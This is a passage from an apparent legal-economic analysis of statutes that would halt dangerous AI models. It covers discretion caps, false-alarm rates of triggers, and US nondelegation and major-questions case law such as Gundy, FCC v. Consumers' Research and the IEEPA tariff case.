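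For AI, a statute could require a halt but let the president lift it by publishing reasons and asking Congress for a vote within a week. The political penalty for lifting the halt is hard to set. In the earlier example, lifting it saves $4 billion when customers have no backups. If the president considers the penalty equivalent to losing only $2 billion, he or she will lift the halt. Customers who foresee this won't buy backups, so the problem that the statute was meant to solve returns. If the president considers the penalty equivalent to losing $5 billion, the halt stands and customers prepare for it.

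If the alarm was false, however, a halt costs $3 billion even with backups and prevents nothing, yet a president who faces a $5 billion political cost for lifting it will leave it in place. The statute could avoid this by making a halt easier to lift after a false alarm. An official could lift it on proof that the trigger never occurred, while lifting a halt for a confirmed danger would require the public reasons and the vote.

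Legislators may not want exceptions to carry any penalty. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, argue that the penalty for breaking a promise is a key reason governments hold back from strong commitments on exchange rates. A legislator who can imagine an AI halt shutting down hospitals in their district has a similar reason to prefer a weak statute.

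### Paying for a decision early or late

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) looks at a different cost, that of working out what the law should require. With a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, lawmakers do this before anyone acts. With a standard, such as a ban on driving too fast, a judge or official does much of this work after people have acted. Rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to follow and apply. Rules therefore cost less overall when the same situation comes up often. People are also more likely to obey a rule, because they can find out more easily what it requires.

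Suppose it costs $20 million to research a good trigger for one kind of AI incident, and $1 million to judge each incident as it comes. The research pays for itself after twenty incidents. Serious incidents of any one kind may be rare, so these costs alone seem to favor leaving the decision to an official. But an official's deliberation also takes time, which matters in an emergency. If a day spent deciding what counts as dangerous allows $50 million of damage, the research pays for itself at the first incident.

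Kaplow also separates when lawmakers decide from how much detail they write into the law. Critics of fixed triggers often imagine a crude one, such as a halt for any model that copies itself, which would also stop a researcher's test in a sealed laboratory. Lawmakers could exempt sealed tests and still decide everything in advance, but the extra detail would take more work to write and would give developers more exceptions to exploit.

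### When legislators hand over the decision

When legislators choose between rules and discretion, they consider the political consequences for themselves as well as which works better. *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran, 1999) compares them to a company deciding whether to make a part or buy it. Writing detailed law takes time and expertise, and committees tend to fill bills with favors for particular districts. Delegating saves that effort but risks an agency doing something legislators dislike. On this theory, members who want to be reelected delegate up to the point where the political disadvantages of the two balance.

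Two of their examples show how much delegation varies. Congress writes tax law in great detail because tax breaks are a valuable way to reward organized groups. It leaves much of airline safety to experts because legislators get little credit for safe flights and a lot of blame for crashes.

To test the theory, Epstein and O'Halloran coded 257 major American laws passed between 1947 and 1992. They calculated the share of each law's main provisions that gave the executive discretion, then reduced it in proportion to how many of fourteen kinds of constraint the law contained, such as time limits, reporting duties and appeals. A law that delegated power in a quarter of its provisions and contained seven of the fourteen constraints would score half of 25 percent, or 12.5 percent. The average score was 18 percent, and only nine laws scored above 50 percent. Scores were about four percentage points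 lower when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency. They were higher in complex policy areas and when the committee behind a bill was unrepresentative of its chamber.

If the pattern holds for AI, Congress will give an official a fairly broad halt power, surround it with procedures, and make it narrower when the president belongs to the other party. AI safety is technical, and like airline safety it brings legislators mostly blame. But Epstein and O'Halloran note that airline safety failures are easy to detect, which makes the regulator easy to supervise. A dangerous ability in a model may stay hidden for months, which weakens the comparison.

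The two authors take their results as evidence against Schoenbrod's claim that legislators delegate to avoid hard choices, since Congress writes its own detailed laws on subjects as contentious as taxes and the minimum wage. But they also say that the areas where Congress delegates most have "only a political downside", which is where Schoenbrod would expect legislators to pass on the blame. Their measure gives every provision equal weight. A law with nineteen reporting provisions and one that lets the president shut down any computer in the country would score no more than 5 percent. The low average is therefore a poor guide to how much power a single emergency clause can confer.

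### How much a cap on the official's choice helps

Congress can also limit discretion directly. Epstein and O'Halloran give the example of a law that lets officials set farm price supports only between 60 and 90 percent of a benchmark.

Suppose the best suspension for a suspect model could be anything from 0 to 28 days, with every length equally likely, and only the official will learn which is best. On the scale used here, −1 is no suspension, 0 is 14 days and 1 is 28 days. The legislature's loss is the square of the gap between the suspension it gets and the best one, so large errors count for much more than small ones.

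If the statute fixes every suspension at 14 days, the gap is simply w, the position of the best policy on the scale. The average loss is

½ ∫ w² dw, from −1 to 1, = 1/3, or about 0.333.

Suppose instead that the decision is made by an official who knows the best policy but always wants 0.4 more, which is between five and six extra days. The gap is always 0.4, so the loss is 0.4² = 0.16. In this example, a well-informed official who is too strict does better than a rule that ignores the facts.

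A cap at 0.6, about 22 days, improves on both. When the best policy is below 0.2, which happens 60 percent of the time, the official wants less than the cap and the loss is still 0.16. In the other 40 percent, the official chooses 0.6 while the best policy lies somewhere between 0.2 and 1. The gap is then anywhere from −0.4 to 0.4, and its average square is 0.4²/3, or about 0.053. The overall loss is

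0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.053 ≈ 0.117.

The best cap is 0.6 because that is the midpoint of the cases where it applies. By the same reasoning, the best cap for any bias between 0 and 1 is 1 minus the bias.

With a bias of 0.7, or about ten extra days, the loss without a cap is 0.7² = 0.49, which is worse than under the fixed rule. The best cap is 0.3, or about 18 days. The official chooses freely 30 percent of the time and is limited by the cap the other 70 percent, so the loss is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.49/3, or about 0.261.

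| Official's bias | Loss under a fixed 14 days | Loss with no cap | Best cap | Loss with that cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.333 | 0.16 | 0.6 (22 days) | 0.117 |
| 0.7 | 0.333 | 0.49 | 0.3 (18 days) | 0.261 |

Without a cap, the official does better than the fixed rule only if the bias is below about 0.58, and the best cap raises that threshold to 1. The legislature doesn't need to know the bias exactly. If it sets the cap at 0.6 and the official turns out to have no bias, the cap adds a loss of only about 0.011.

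It does need to know the direction of the bias, because a cap does nothing about an official who is too lenient. Time inconsistency gives some reason to expect leniency, since the costs of a halt are immediate and visible. A minimum can correct for this. For a bias of 0.4 toward leniency, the best minimum is −0.6, or between five and six days. A statute could therefore require a short halt once the trigger occurs and let the official decide, up to a limit, how much longer it should last.

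### False alarms and missed dangers

So far the official has known the facts, but a trigger often relies on uncertain evidence. Suppose a safety office receives 10,000 incident reports, and 1 percent of them involve a dangerous model. An automatic test detects 95 percent of the dangerous cases and gives a false alarm in 5 percent of the safe ones. It will halt 95 of the 100 dangerous models and 495 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only 95 of the 590 halts, or about 16 percent, are justified.

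The test produces many false alarms despite its small error rate because safe cases are so common. If 10 percent of reports involved a dangerous model, about 68 percent of halts would be justified, but at 0.1 percent, only about 2 percent would be. Nobody has reliable figures for how many reports about frontier models would involve a dangerous one. That share also depends on which events count as reports, a choice that the AI Kill Switch Act's drafters faced when they defined an incident.

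A low share of justified halts doesn't by itself make the trigger a bad one. A halt is worthwhile on average when the probability of danger, multiplied by the harm the halt would prevent, is greater than the cost of the halt. In other words, the probability must exceed

cost of the halt ÷ harm prevented.

If a halt costs $50 million and would prevent $200 million of harm, the official should be at least 25 percent sure that the threat is real, so an alarm that is right 16 percent of the time isn't enough. If the halt would prevent $1 billion of harm, 5 percent is enough. A halt may not prevent all the threatened harm, because a model that has already copied itself elsewhere may keep running. If it would prevent only half the harm, the official needs to be twice as sure.

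Legislators can make the trigger stricter, but then it will miss more dangers. Compare the first test with one that detects 80 percent of dangerous cases and gives false alarms in 1 percent of safe ones:

| Test | Halts | Dangerous models halted | Dangerous models missed | Share of halts justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 590 | 95 | 5 | 16% |
| Strict | 179 | 80 | 20 | 45% |

The sensitive test catches 15 more dangerous models than the strict test but requires 411 more halts, or about 27 for each additional model caught. It is the better choice only if catching a dangerous model prevents more than about 27 times the harm a halt causes. If catching one prevents ten times that harm, the average halt under the sensitive test is still worthwhile, but the strict test does more good overall. The sensitive test is probably right for a possible pandemic and probably wrong for a model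 that helps with minor fraud.

A second test can reduce the conflict. If every model that fails the sensitive test takes another, equally accurate one, about 90 dangerous models and 25 safe ones will fail both, so 78 percent of the remaining halts are justified. The statute could require a pause of a few hours after the first alarm, when a halt does little harm, and a longer suspension only after the second. These figures hold only if the tests make independent mistakes, and two laboratories that rely on the same records from the developer may make the same one.

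Frequent false alarms also weaken the commitment. If five of every six halts turn out to be mistaken, customers will complain to legislators, who can repeal the statute or make exceptions easier. Even a sensible trigger may therefore be repealed or weakened before the danger it was written for arises.

### What the models leave out

All these calculations assume that the range of possible dangers is known. In the suspension example, no model ever needs to stay off for more than 28 days. If a new kind of danger called for twelve weeks, a 22-day cap would be far too short. Because the loss grows with the square of the error, the cap would do more harm than good if such dangers came up in more than about one in 450 cases. A legislature can reduce this risk by allowing longer suspensions with its own approval, so that the cap limits only what the official can do alone.

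Kydland and Prescott assume that society agrees on what it wants, and Barro and Gordon give their central bank the preferences of a typical citizen. People disagree about AI more deeply than these assumptions allow. The ratio of the disruption a halt causes to the harm it prevents depends on how much weight to give a patient whose treatment is delayed today against a disaster that may never happen. A legislator who thinks the harm is ten times the disruption will want the strict test, while one who thinks it is fifty times will want the sensitive test. Economic analysis cannot determine which of them is right. But legislators can debate the ratio openly, decide how much disruption they are willing to accept, and write the result into the statute, for instance by specifying how sure the official must be before ordering a halt.

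Developers will also adapt to the trigger the legislature chooses. If copying a model to an outside server causes an automatic halt, a developer might reclassify a partner's servers as its own. If such tactics cut the sensitive test's detection rate from 95 to 50 percent, the test would miss 50 dangerous models instead of 5 and still halt the same 495 safe ones. A vague standard is harder to evade this way, but a developer can exaggerate the cost of a safety measure while the regulator is still deciding what the standard requires, because the developer usually knows that cost better than the regulator does.

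The biased official in the suspension example is fairly benign, wanting what the legislature wants, only more of it. A corrupt official might suspend a model because its developer criticized the president or competes with a friend's company. A cap on the length of suspensions offers little protection against this, because a five-day suspension in the week of a product launch can do serious damage and still be well under the cap.

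## Court decisions on how much power Congress may delegate

Once a legislature decides how much to leave to an official, it must write a statute that courts will uphold. In the United States, Article I of the Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and the nondelegation doctrine forbids Congress from transferring that power to anyone else. Yet every statute leaves some decisions to the people who carry it out. Judges have tried since the early republic to define how much Congress may leave to others, and in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) the Supreme Court acknowledged that it has "almost always" found the challenged statute acceptable.

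### Laws that take effect on a finding

An early ruling concerned the cargo of a brig called the *Aurora*. During the Napoleonic Wars, Britain and France both interfered with American trade, and in 1810 Congress passed a law to pressure them. If one country revoked its restrictions, the president would announce it, and the other would have three months to do the same or face a ban on its goods. James Madison announced that November that France had complied. Britain did not, so the ban on British goods took effect, and officials seized the *Aurora*'s cargo.

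According to the Supreme Court's later account in *Field v. Clark* (1892), the owner's lawyer argued that Congress had given Madison's proclamation the force of a law. The other side replied that Congress had made the law and had only specified what would count as evidence of a fact. In 1813 the Court agreed that Congress could revive a ban "either expressly or conditionally". The law was valid even though Madison's finding was doubtful, since he had relied on a letter from Napoleon's foreign minister and the French kept seizing American ships.

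A mandated halt has the same structure as the 1810 law, because Congress chooses the response and leaves somebody else to find the fact.

Congress had already gone further in 1794, when it let the president forbid ships to leave port "whenever, in his opinion, the public safety shall so require", but only while Congress was not in session and for a limited period. This power was close to a discretionary halt order because it depended on the president's opinion rather than on an event that others could check.

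*Field v. Clark* concerned an 1890 tariff law that let in sugar, molasses, coffee, tea and hides free of duty. The president had to suspend this exemption for a country that exported these goods if he deemed its duties on American products "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable". Congress set the duties that would then apply, such as three cents a pound on coffee, and let the president decide how long they lasted. The Supreme Court upheld the law and called the president "the mere agent of the law-making department", who had only to declare that an event had occurred.

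Justice Lamar and Chief Justice Fuller thought that this part of the law did delegate legislative power. They had a point, because deciding whether a duty is unreasonable takes a kind of judgment that deciding whether it exists does not. A statute that ordered a halt whenever a model posed an "unreasonable" danger would appear to be triggered by a fact but would leave the official to make a similar judgment.

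### The intelligible principle and the two laws that failed

By the 1920s Congress was asking presidents for more complicated findings. A 1922 law told the president to adjust tariffs to equalize production costs in the United States and abroad. He raised the duty on the chemical barium dioxide from four to six cents a pound, and the importer J. W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. sued. Chief Justice Taft wrote the unanimous opinion upholding the law in 1928. According to Justia's *Delegation of Legislative Power*, he called it "a breach of the National fundamental law" for Congress to give up its legislative power, but thought that each branch could call on the others for help. Congress stayed within the Constitution if it laid down "an intelligible principle" for the official to follow.

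Seven years later the Court found two delegations that had no such principle, both in the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, part of Franklin Roosevelt's response to the Depression. In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, the Court struck down a section that let the president ban interstate shipments of "hot oil", meaning oil produced in excess of state quotas. The section specified precisely what he could ban but not when or why he should ban it, and it left him free to do nothing.

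*A. L. A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* concerned a much wider power. The president could approve "codes of fair competition" for whole industries, with little guidance beyond the aim of reviving the economy. Justice Neil Gorsuch (2019) recounts in *Gundy v. United States* that a group of New York poultry butchers wrote a code that often made it a federal crime to let customers choose their own chickens. Kosher butchers struggled to comply, and prosecutors brought dozens of charges against a kosher firm run by the Schechter family. Justice Cardozo called the law "delegation running riot", and the Court struck it down.

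A halt statute could fail in either way. If it let an official disconnect a model from the internet but gave no guidance on when to do so, it would repeat the fault in the hot-oil law. If it let the president approve whatever safety code the largest AI developers wrote, it would closely resemble the poultry law.

### Broad powers that survived

The Court has not struck down a federal statute for delegating too much power since 1935, and it has upheld some very broad delegations. During the Second World War, Congress let a Price Administrator set maximum prices across much of the economy. The prices had to be "generally fair and equitable" and serve the statute's purposes, which included preventing inflation, and he had to consider what goods had cost in early October 1941. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), which involved a Boston meat dealer convicted of selling beef above the maximum price,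 the Court upheld the statute. It reasoned that a delegation fails only if the statute gives so little guidance that nobody could tell whether the official had obeyed Congress.

*Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) concerned a statute that required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set air-quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health". Justice Scalia, writing for a unanimous Court on this issue, read "requisite" to mean neither stricter nor looser than necessary, and held that this gave the EPA enough guidance. He added that Congress must give more guidance when it grants more power. For example, Congress needs to say almost nothing about how to define a country grain elevator, but must give substantial guidance for standards that affect the whole economy.

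The lower court in *Whitman* had suggested that the EPA could save the statute by reading its own powers more narrowly. Scalia rejected this because an agency that chose its own limits would be exercising the very power that Congress was not allowed to give it. Henry Richardson proposes that agencies should refine vague statutory ends in public. Rules made that way might make an AI safety office's decisions more democratic, but under Scalia's reasoning they could not save a statute that gave the office no guidance.

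### The attempt to tighten the test

In 2019 the doctrine seemed about to become stricter. A 2006 federal law required sex offenders to register, but Congress could not agree on how to treat the roughly 500,000 people convicted before the law passed, so it gave the attorney general authority to "specify the applicability" of the law to them. One attorney general did not require them to register for six months, and later ones applied different requirements. Herman Gundy, who had pleaded guilty in 2005, faced up to ten more years in prison for failing to register.

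In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), the Court upheld the federal sex offender registration law by five votes to three, without a majority opinion. Justice Kagan wrote for four justices that the law required the attorney general to register people convicted before its passage as soon as feasible, which left little discretion. Justice Alito supplied the fifth vote but said he was willing to reconsider the Court's approach in a later case.

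Gorsuch dissented, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Thomas. He found nothing about feasibility in the clause at issue, and he thought the Court had used Taft's passing phrase to permit almost any delegation. In his view, Congress may give authority to the other branches in only three ways. It may make the policy decisions and let an official "fill up the details". It may make a rule depend on an official's factual finding, as it did in the case of the *Aurora*. Or it may give wide discretion over matters that the Constitution already assigns to the executive or the courts, such as parts of foreign affairs. A judge applying this view would ask whether the official only finds facts, whether the statute names the relevant facts and criteria, and, above all, whether Congress made the policy judgments.

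Gorsuch cited one modern case, *Touby v. United States* (1991), that he thought came closer to these questions. Congress had let the attorney general ban a new drug temporarily if this was "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". Before acting, the attorney general had to consider the drug's history and pattern of abuse, how widespread and serious the abuse was, and any risk to public health. The Court unanimously upheld the power. Of the powers the Court has reviewed, this power is probably the most like a temporary halt order, because the official acts quickly, against one product, before the normal procedure is complete.

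With Alito's vote, Gorsuch seemed to be one justice short of a majority. Brett Kavanaugh had joined the Court too late to take part in *Gundy*, and many lawyers expected him to side with Gorsuch. In 2025 the Court decided a test case about a charge on telephone companies that pays for service to rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect a "sufficient" amount but had set no rate or limit. Consumers' Research, a nonprofit, argued that this let the agency set any tax it wanted.

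The Supreme Court rejected the challenge by six votes to three. Kagan, now writing for a majority that included Roberts, asked whether Congress had made clear the general policy the agency had to pursue and the boundaries of its power. She read "sufficient" as both a minimum and a maximum. She wrote that a friend asked to order sufficient food for five people would not be following instructions if 500 boxes of pizza arrived. The statute also said whom the program was for and which services it could cover. Congress had called those services "evolving", which the majority accepted because a law tied to the technology of 1996 would soon have been useless. A statute on frontier models could likewise let an official update technical definitions, as long as the purpose and criteria stayed the same.

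The majority also refused to treat a numerical limit as a substitute for guidance. Under the rule Consumers' Research wanted, Congress could have let the FCC collect up to $5 trillion, because that amount would be a limit. A halt statute would have the same flaw if it let an official suspend any model for up to fourteen days for any reason, because the time limit would give the official no guidance about the purpose of the power.

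Gorsuch, joined by Thomas and Alito, replied that the charge had risen from less than 4 percent of the companies' relevant revenue in 1998 to nearly 37 percent without any change in the statute. In all three main opinions, however, the justices stressed that judges should read a delegation in context and expect Congress to give more guidance when it delegates a wider power, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. The Harvard Law Review's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* still called it "another bad year for nondelegation".

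Kavanaugh joined the majority and wrote separately to defend the existing test. He argued that presidents have to use judgment in carrying out laws, and that a stricter rule could weaken their constitutional authority to do so. He was more worried about agencies whose heads the president cannot dismiss at will.

The decision also bears on mandated halts that depend on a private laboratory's report. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. It later allowed coal companies to propose prices that an agency could accept, reject or change. The telephone charge survived partly because the private company that helped calculate it only made recommendations. If a laboratory's report automatically shut down a model, the developer could argue that Congress had given public power to a private body,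 perhaps one that worked for the developer's competitors. The statute could avoid much of this risk by requiring an official to check the report and issue the order, although this would take time and let the official refuse.

### When old statutes meet new problems

The nondelegation doctrine concerns whether Congress may delegate a power, but much of the recent litigation has been about whether Congress actually did. Under the major questions doctrine, an official who claims a power of vast economic or political significance must show that Congress clearly granted it. Judges are especially suspicious when an agency finds a sweeping new power in an old statute.

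*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) concerned a statute that required the EPA to base its limits on power-plant emissions on the "best system of emission reduction". The EPA read this to include moving electricity generation from coal to cleaner sources across the country. The Court held, six to three, that Congress would not have made such a large decision in such vague words. The next year, it used similar reasoning to stop the cancellation of about $430 billion in student debt, even though the government relied on a statute written for emergencies.

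In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court considered the doctrine in a case about a president's emergency powers. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president deal with an unusual and extraordinary foreign threat after declaring a national emergency. Among other things, he may "regulate", block or prohibit imports. In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs on almost every trading partner. At one point the combined rate on most Chinese goods was 145 percent.

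Six justices held that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Roberts wrote for them that a tariff is a tax and that the government could not identify any statute in which the power to "regulate" included a power to tax. None of the other verbs in IEEPA's list of powers concerned raising revenue either. This part of the decision binds lower courts.

Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined the parts of Roberts's opinion that relied on the major questions doctrine. Those three justices thought the doctrine also applies to emergency statutes, since a president can use an emergency as a pretext for taking power from Congress. They noted that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in almost fifty years, and that laws that do grant tariff powers usually set limits, such as a maximum of 15 percent for 150 days. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the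 case, so they saw no need for the doctrine.

Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Thomas and Alito. He argued that tariffs are a traditional way to regulate imports and that Congress would have understood this when it passed IEEPA. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026), he considered this clear enough to satisfy the major questions doctrine. He also thought the doctrine should not apply in foreign affairs. Thomas went further in a separate dissent. According to Gorsuch, Thomas would let Congress hand most of its powers, including the power over tariffs, to the president without limit.

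The binding part of the tariff decision is narrow as applied to AI, because a halt order prohibits something rather than taxing it, and IEEPA expressly allows the president to prohibit certain transactions in which foreigners have an interest. A developer challenging a halt order would therefore have to rely on the major questions doctrine, which only three justices have applied in a case about a foreign emergency. The developer would have better odds if the order rested on an old statute about domestic commerce. All six justices in the *West Virginia* majority took part in the tariff case, and the three of them who dissented in the tariff case objected to using the doctrine in foreign affairs, not domestic ones.

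Congress can remove most of this uncertainty by passing a statute that expressly authorizes an official to halt AI models. That is one of the strongest legal arguments for acting in advance. The statute should also define the limits of that power, because an official with clear authority to halt one dangerous model might later claim authority to stop all AI training in the country.

### Who decides what the statute means

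Until 2024, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, even when the dispute was about the agency's own powers. This rule came from a 1984 case involving the oil company Chevron. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which herring fishers objected to paying for the observers the government placed on their boats. The Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means.

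Suppose a statute allows an official to halt a model that threatens "critical infrastructure", and the official applies it to a model that is disrupting online advertising. Before *Loper Bright*, a judge who found the phrase ambiguous would have asked whether the official's reading was reasonable. Now the judge would ask whether advertising networks are critical infrastructure under the best reading of the law. The official may not learn the answer until after the halt, and judges may disagree about it.

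*Loper Bright* still lets Congress expressly give an agency discretion. A statute could say that the safety office shall decide by rule which systems count as critical infrastructure. Judges would then check that the office stayed within the limits of that grant and reasoned sensibly, but they would not draw up the list themselves. The decision also leaves room for courts to defer to the agency on technical facts, such as whether a model tried to disable a power station. Its main effect on a halt statute is to make silence risky, so legislators who want an official to settle the meaning of a term quickly need to say so in the statute.

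In the telephone case, Kavanaugh argued that *Loper Bright* and the major questions doctrine already address many of the concerns about broad delegation. This argument is strongest when a statute sets limits that judges can enforce. If Congress clearly gives an official nearly unlimited power, a judge who interprets the statute independently will conclude that the official has that power.

### The dispute over the founding

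Gorsuch defends his stricter test as the original meaning of the Constitution, so its prospects depend partly on historical evidence. In *Delegation at the Founding*, Mortenson and Bagley (2021) argue that the Constitution was not originally understood to contain any nondelegation doctrine. They argue that the founders saw nothing wrong with delegation as a matter of legal theory and did not expect judges to enforce limits on it.

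Early statutes offer plenty of support for broad delegation, and Kavanaugh's opinion in the telephone case lists several. In 1789 Congress provided pensions for wounded soldiers under whatever regulations the president might make. In 1790 it let three officials grant patents for inventions they considered "sufficiently useful and important", and let the president write the rules for trade with Native American tribes. The embargo power it gave the president in 1794 was broader still.

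Ilan Wurman replied in *Nondelegation at the Founding* (2021) that members of the early Congresses did object to some delegations on constitutional grounds. In 1791, for example, the House debated whether to let the president choose mail routes. Opponents said this would give him legislative power. The House rejected the proposal and instead passed a law that listed the routes town by town.

That episode is weaker evidence than it first appears, because members of Congress had an obvious interest in controlling which towns in their districts got mail service, and the same law gave the postmaster general some discretion over routes. Mortenson and Bagley's examples also have limits. Pensions and patents are benefits, and embargoes and trade with the tribes concerned relations with other nations. Few of the early laws let officials write rules for ordinary private conduct inside the country,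 which is what most concerns Gorsuch. A halt order against an American developer would fall into that disputed area. The history seems too mixed either to rule out such an order or to show that the founders would have accepted one without limits.

### Two clauses compared

Suppose Congress is considering two versions of a halt power. The broader one reads:

> The director may halt any model when the public interest requires.

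The narrower one reads:

> If a model copies itself to an outside server in at least two of twenty runs of the test in Schedule 1, the director must within 24 hours cut off its access to outside tools, close it to new users or suspend all use. The order ends after fourteen days.

Under the present test, the public-interest clause might survive. The Court has upheld similar language, including a 1934 law under which the FCC licenses radio stations in the "public interest", because the rest of each statute gave the phrase a narrower meaning. If the clause sat in a long statute about preventing mass casualties and attacks on infrastructure, judges would probably read "public interest" to mean preventing those harms. If it stood alone, it would resemble the hot-oil law, which also authorized a measure without saying when to use it. The clause would also cover every model in the economy, so the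 Court would expect more guidance than usual.

Even if judges upheld the clause, they would choose its limits. A director who halted a model might not learn until a year later whether the law covered it. Judges might decide that the law covered the electricity traders' model that threatened a blackout but not a model for influencing voters.

Gorsuch would almost certainly reject the public-interest clause unless the case fell within the president's own constitutional powers. The clause gives the director no particular fact to find and no criteria to apply. It also leaves the director to make policy judgments about how dangerous a model must be and how much disruption to accept.

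The copying clause easily passes the current test for delegation. Its policy is to contain models that copy themselves, and its boundaries are the copying test, the three measures and the fourteen-day limit. The trigger should also satisfy Justice Gorsuch, because the director finds a fact and the law then requires a response, as in the *Aurora* case.

He might still object to the choice among the three measures. Closing a model to new users does little harm to a hospital that already depends on it, while suspending all use could be dangerous. A judge could reasonably call choosing between them a policy decision, not a detail. Congress could address this by linking each measure to a test result, for instance by requiring a full suspension only if the model copied itself in ten or more runs. It should also put the test in the statute, since an official who could rewrite the test could make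 almost any model pass or fail.

| Question | Public-interest clause | Copying clause |
|---|---|---|
| Does it satisfy the present test? | Probably, if the rest of the statute narrows it | Yes |
| Does it satisfy Gorsuch's test? | Almost certainly not | Probably, though the choice of measures is open to attack |
| Does it clearly authorize halting one model? | Yes | Yes, if the model fails the test |
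| Does it cover the blackout case? | Yes | No |

Under the narrower clause, the director could do nothing about the traders' model in the last row, because it never copied itself to an outside server. To cover unforeseen dangers, Congress could add a clause modeled on the temporary drug power. It might let the director suspend a model for fourteen days to avoid an imminent hazard to life or to the power supply, after considering the severity of the threat, the strength of the evidence and the effect on users. The present Court would very likely uphold such a clause. Gorsuch's view is harder to predict, because he praised the questions the Court asked about the drug law without fully endorsing the answers it reached.

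### National security and foreign affairs

A president who ordered a halt would probably call it a matter of national security, which can affect how much power courts let Congress delegate. In the telephone case, Kavanaugh wrote that the nondelegation doctrine has an even smaller role in national security because the president has some constitutional powers of his own. Gorsuch, dissenting in *Gundy*, likewise wrote that Congress may grant wide discretion over matters within the executive's own authority.

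*Delegating War Powers* (2024) describes modern authorizations of war as broad delegations that leave the president to decide whether and when to start fighting. These may support a similar delegation of the choice to shut down an AI system, though the comparison is limited because the Constitution gives the president command of the armed forces and no clause puts him in charge of commercial software.

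The answer therefore depends on what the order does. If a foreign military has stolen a model and is using it against American power stations, the president's own powers are relevant and even a vague statute might be enough. The same reasoning applies, though less strongly, if the order only stops an American company from serving customers abroad. An order that cuts off a hospital in Ohio from a model in Virginia regulates domestic business, whatever the reason for it. The Court considered a comparable claim in 1952, after Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Truman argued that the army needed the steel, but the Court ruled that he could not take over private industry without authority from Congress.

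The tariff case did not settle whether the major questions doctrine has an exception for foreign affairs. Three justices refused to make such an exception for tariffs, three would have made one, and three did not need to decide. Roberts also limited his reasoning to the tariff power, which belongs to Congress alone in peacetime. Adding the words "national security" to the public-interest clause would improve the clause's chances in some cases, but a drafter could not count on those words in a purely domestic case.

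### Constitutional permission and democratic consent

Congress can satisfy the current test without making the hard choices, because judges mainly examine what a statute says, and a statute can contain an intelligible principle that nobody debated. In Gundy v. United States, the Court upheld a sex offender registration law even though members of Congress could not agree on how to treat people convicted before it passed. Justice Gorsuch objected, much as David Schoenbrod does, that the members had shifted the blame to others. The Court could likewise uphold a halt statute even if Congress never discussed what would happen to hospitals that use the halted model.

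The Supreme Court can strike down a law that has strong democratic support. Voters gave Roosevelt's party a large majority in 1932, and the Congress they elected passed the National Industrial Recovery Act the next year. The Court struck down its most important provisions in 1935. Voters had clearly wanted action on the economy, but few had asked for specific federal rules such as those on how buyers could choose chickens.

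Kavanaugh answers worries about accountability by arguing that voters elect the president, who supervises most officials. Jerry Mashaw defends delegation with a similar argument, which has the same weaknesses. Legislators would be better placed to object to a particular order if they could easily reverse it. But as Roberts pointed out in the tariff case, Congress can end an emergency under IEEPA only by passing a law, and overriding a presidential veto requires two-thirds of each house. A clear majority of both houses could therefore oppose a halt order and be unable to lift it, and the intelligible principle test does not prevent this.

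## Court decisions on who may hold the power and how Congress can take it back

Congress used to be able to cancel executive acts more easily. From the 1930s on, it included in many statutes a legislative veto, which let one or both houses overturn an official's decision by majority vote, without the president's signature. IEEPA, the emergency statute in the tariff case, originally included one. According to Legal Planet's *Bring Back the Legislative Veto* (2026), a majority of both houses could overturn a president's emergency measures. Opponents could not block the vote with a filibuster, the Senate tactic of prolonging debate until 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it.

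### The end of the legislative veto

Jagdish Chadha came to the United States from Kenya as a student and stayed after his visa expired. In 1974 an immigration judge found that deportation would cause him extreme hardship and suspended it. The immigration statute let either house of Congress overturn such a suspension, and in December 1975 the House of Representatives overturned those of Chadha and five other people, without debate or a recorded vote.

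In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court sided with Chadha because the House had changed his legal rights on its own. Under the Constitution, a measure that changes people's legal rights must pass both houses and go to the president for signature or veto. A legislative veto by both houses would also have been invalid, because it would still have bypassed the president. Justice White warned in dissent that Congress would have to choose between writing impossibly detailed laws and surrendering its lawmaking role to the executive.

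The Court removed the veto from the immigration statute but left the official's power in place. Diedrich (2026), in *Delegation Running Ratchet*, points out that this gave the official more power than Congress had granted. The ruling invalidated all of the nearly 300 legislative vetoes Congress had adopted over fifty years. Glassman, in *SCOTUS, tariffs, IEEPA, and the legislative veto*, argues that Congress therefore never enacted IEEPA in its present form.

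This is a problem for legitimacy as well as law. Legislators who accept a broad power because they can cancel its misuse have not agreed to it without that check. A halt statute could provide that the director's power ends if a court strikes down the legislature's check on it.

### The retrieval problem

Without a legislative veto, Congress has to pass a law to cancel a halt order, and the president can veto that law. Overriding the president takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so as few as 34 senators could keep an order in force even if the other 501 members of Congress wanted to end it.

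At the tariff argument in November 2025, the government's lawyer said that Congress could amend IEEPA if it disliked the president's actions. Justice Gorsuch replied that Congress had a "serious retrieval problem", because it can give a power away by a bare majority but needs a supermajority to get it back. Justice Barrett raised the same concern. Amar (2026) adds in *The future of the Major Questions Doctrine* that presidents are generally glad to sign laws that give them power, and therefore wants courts to avoid reading broad powers into statutes.

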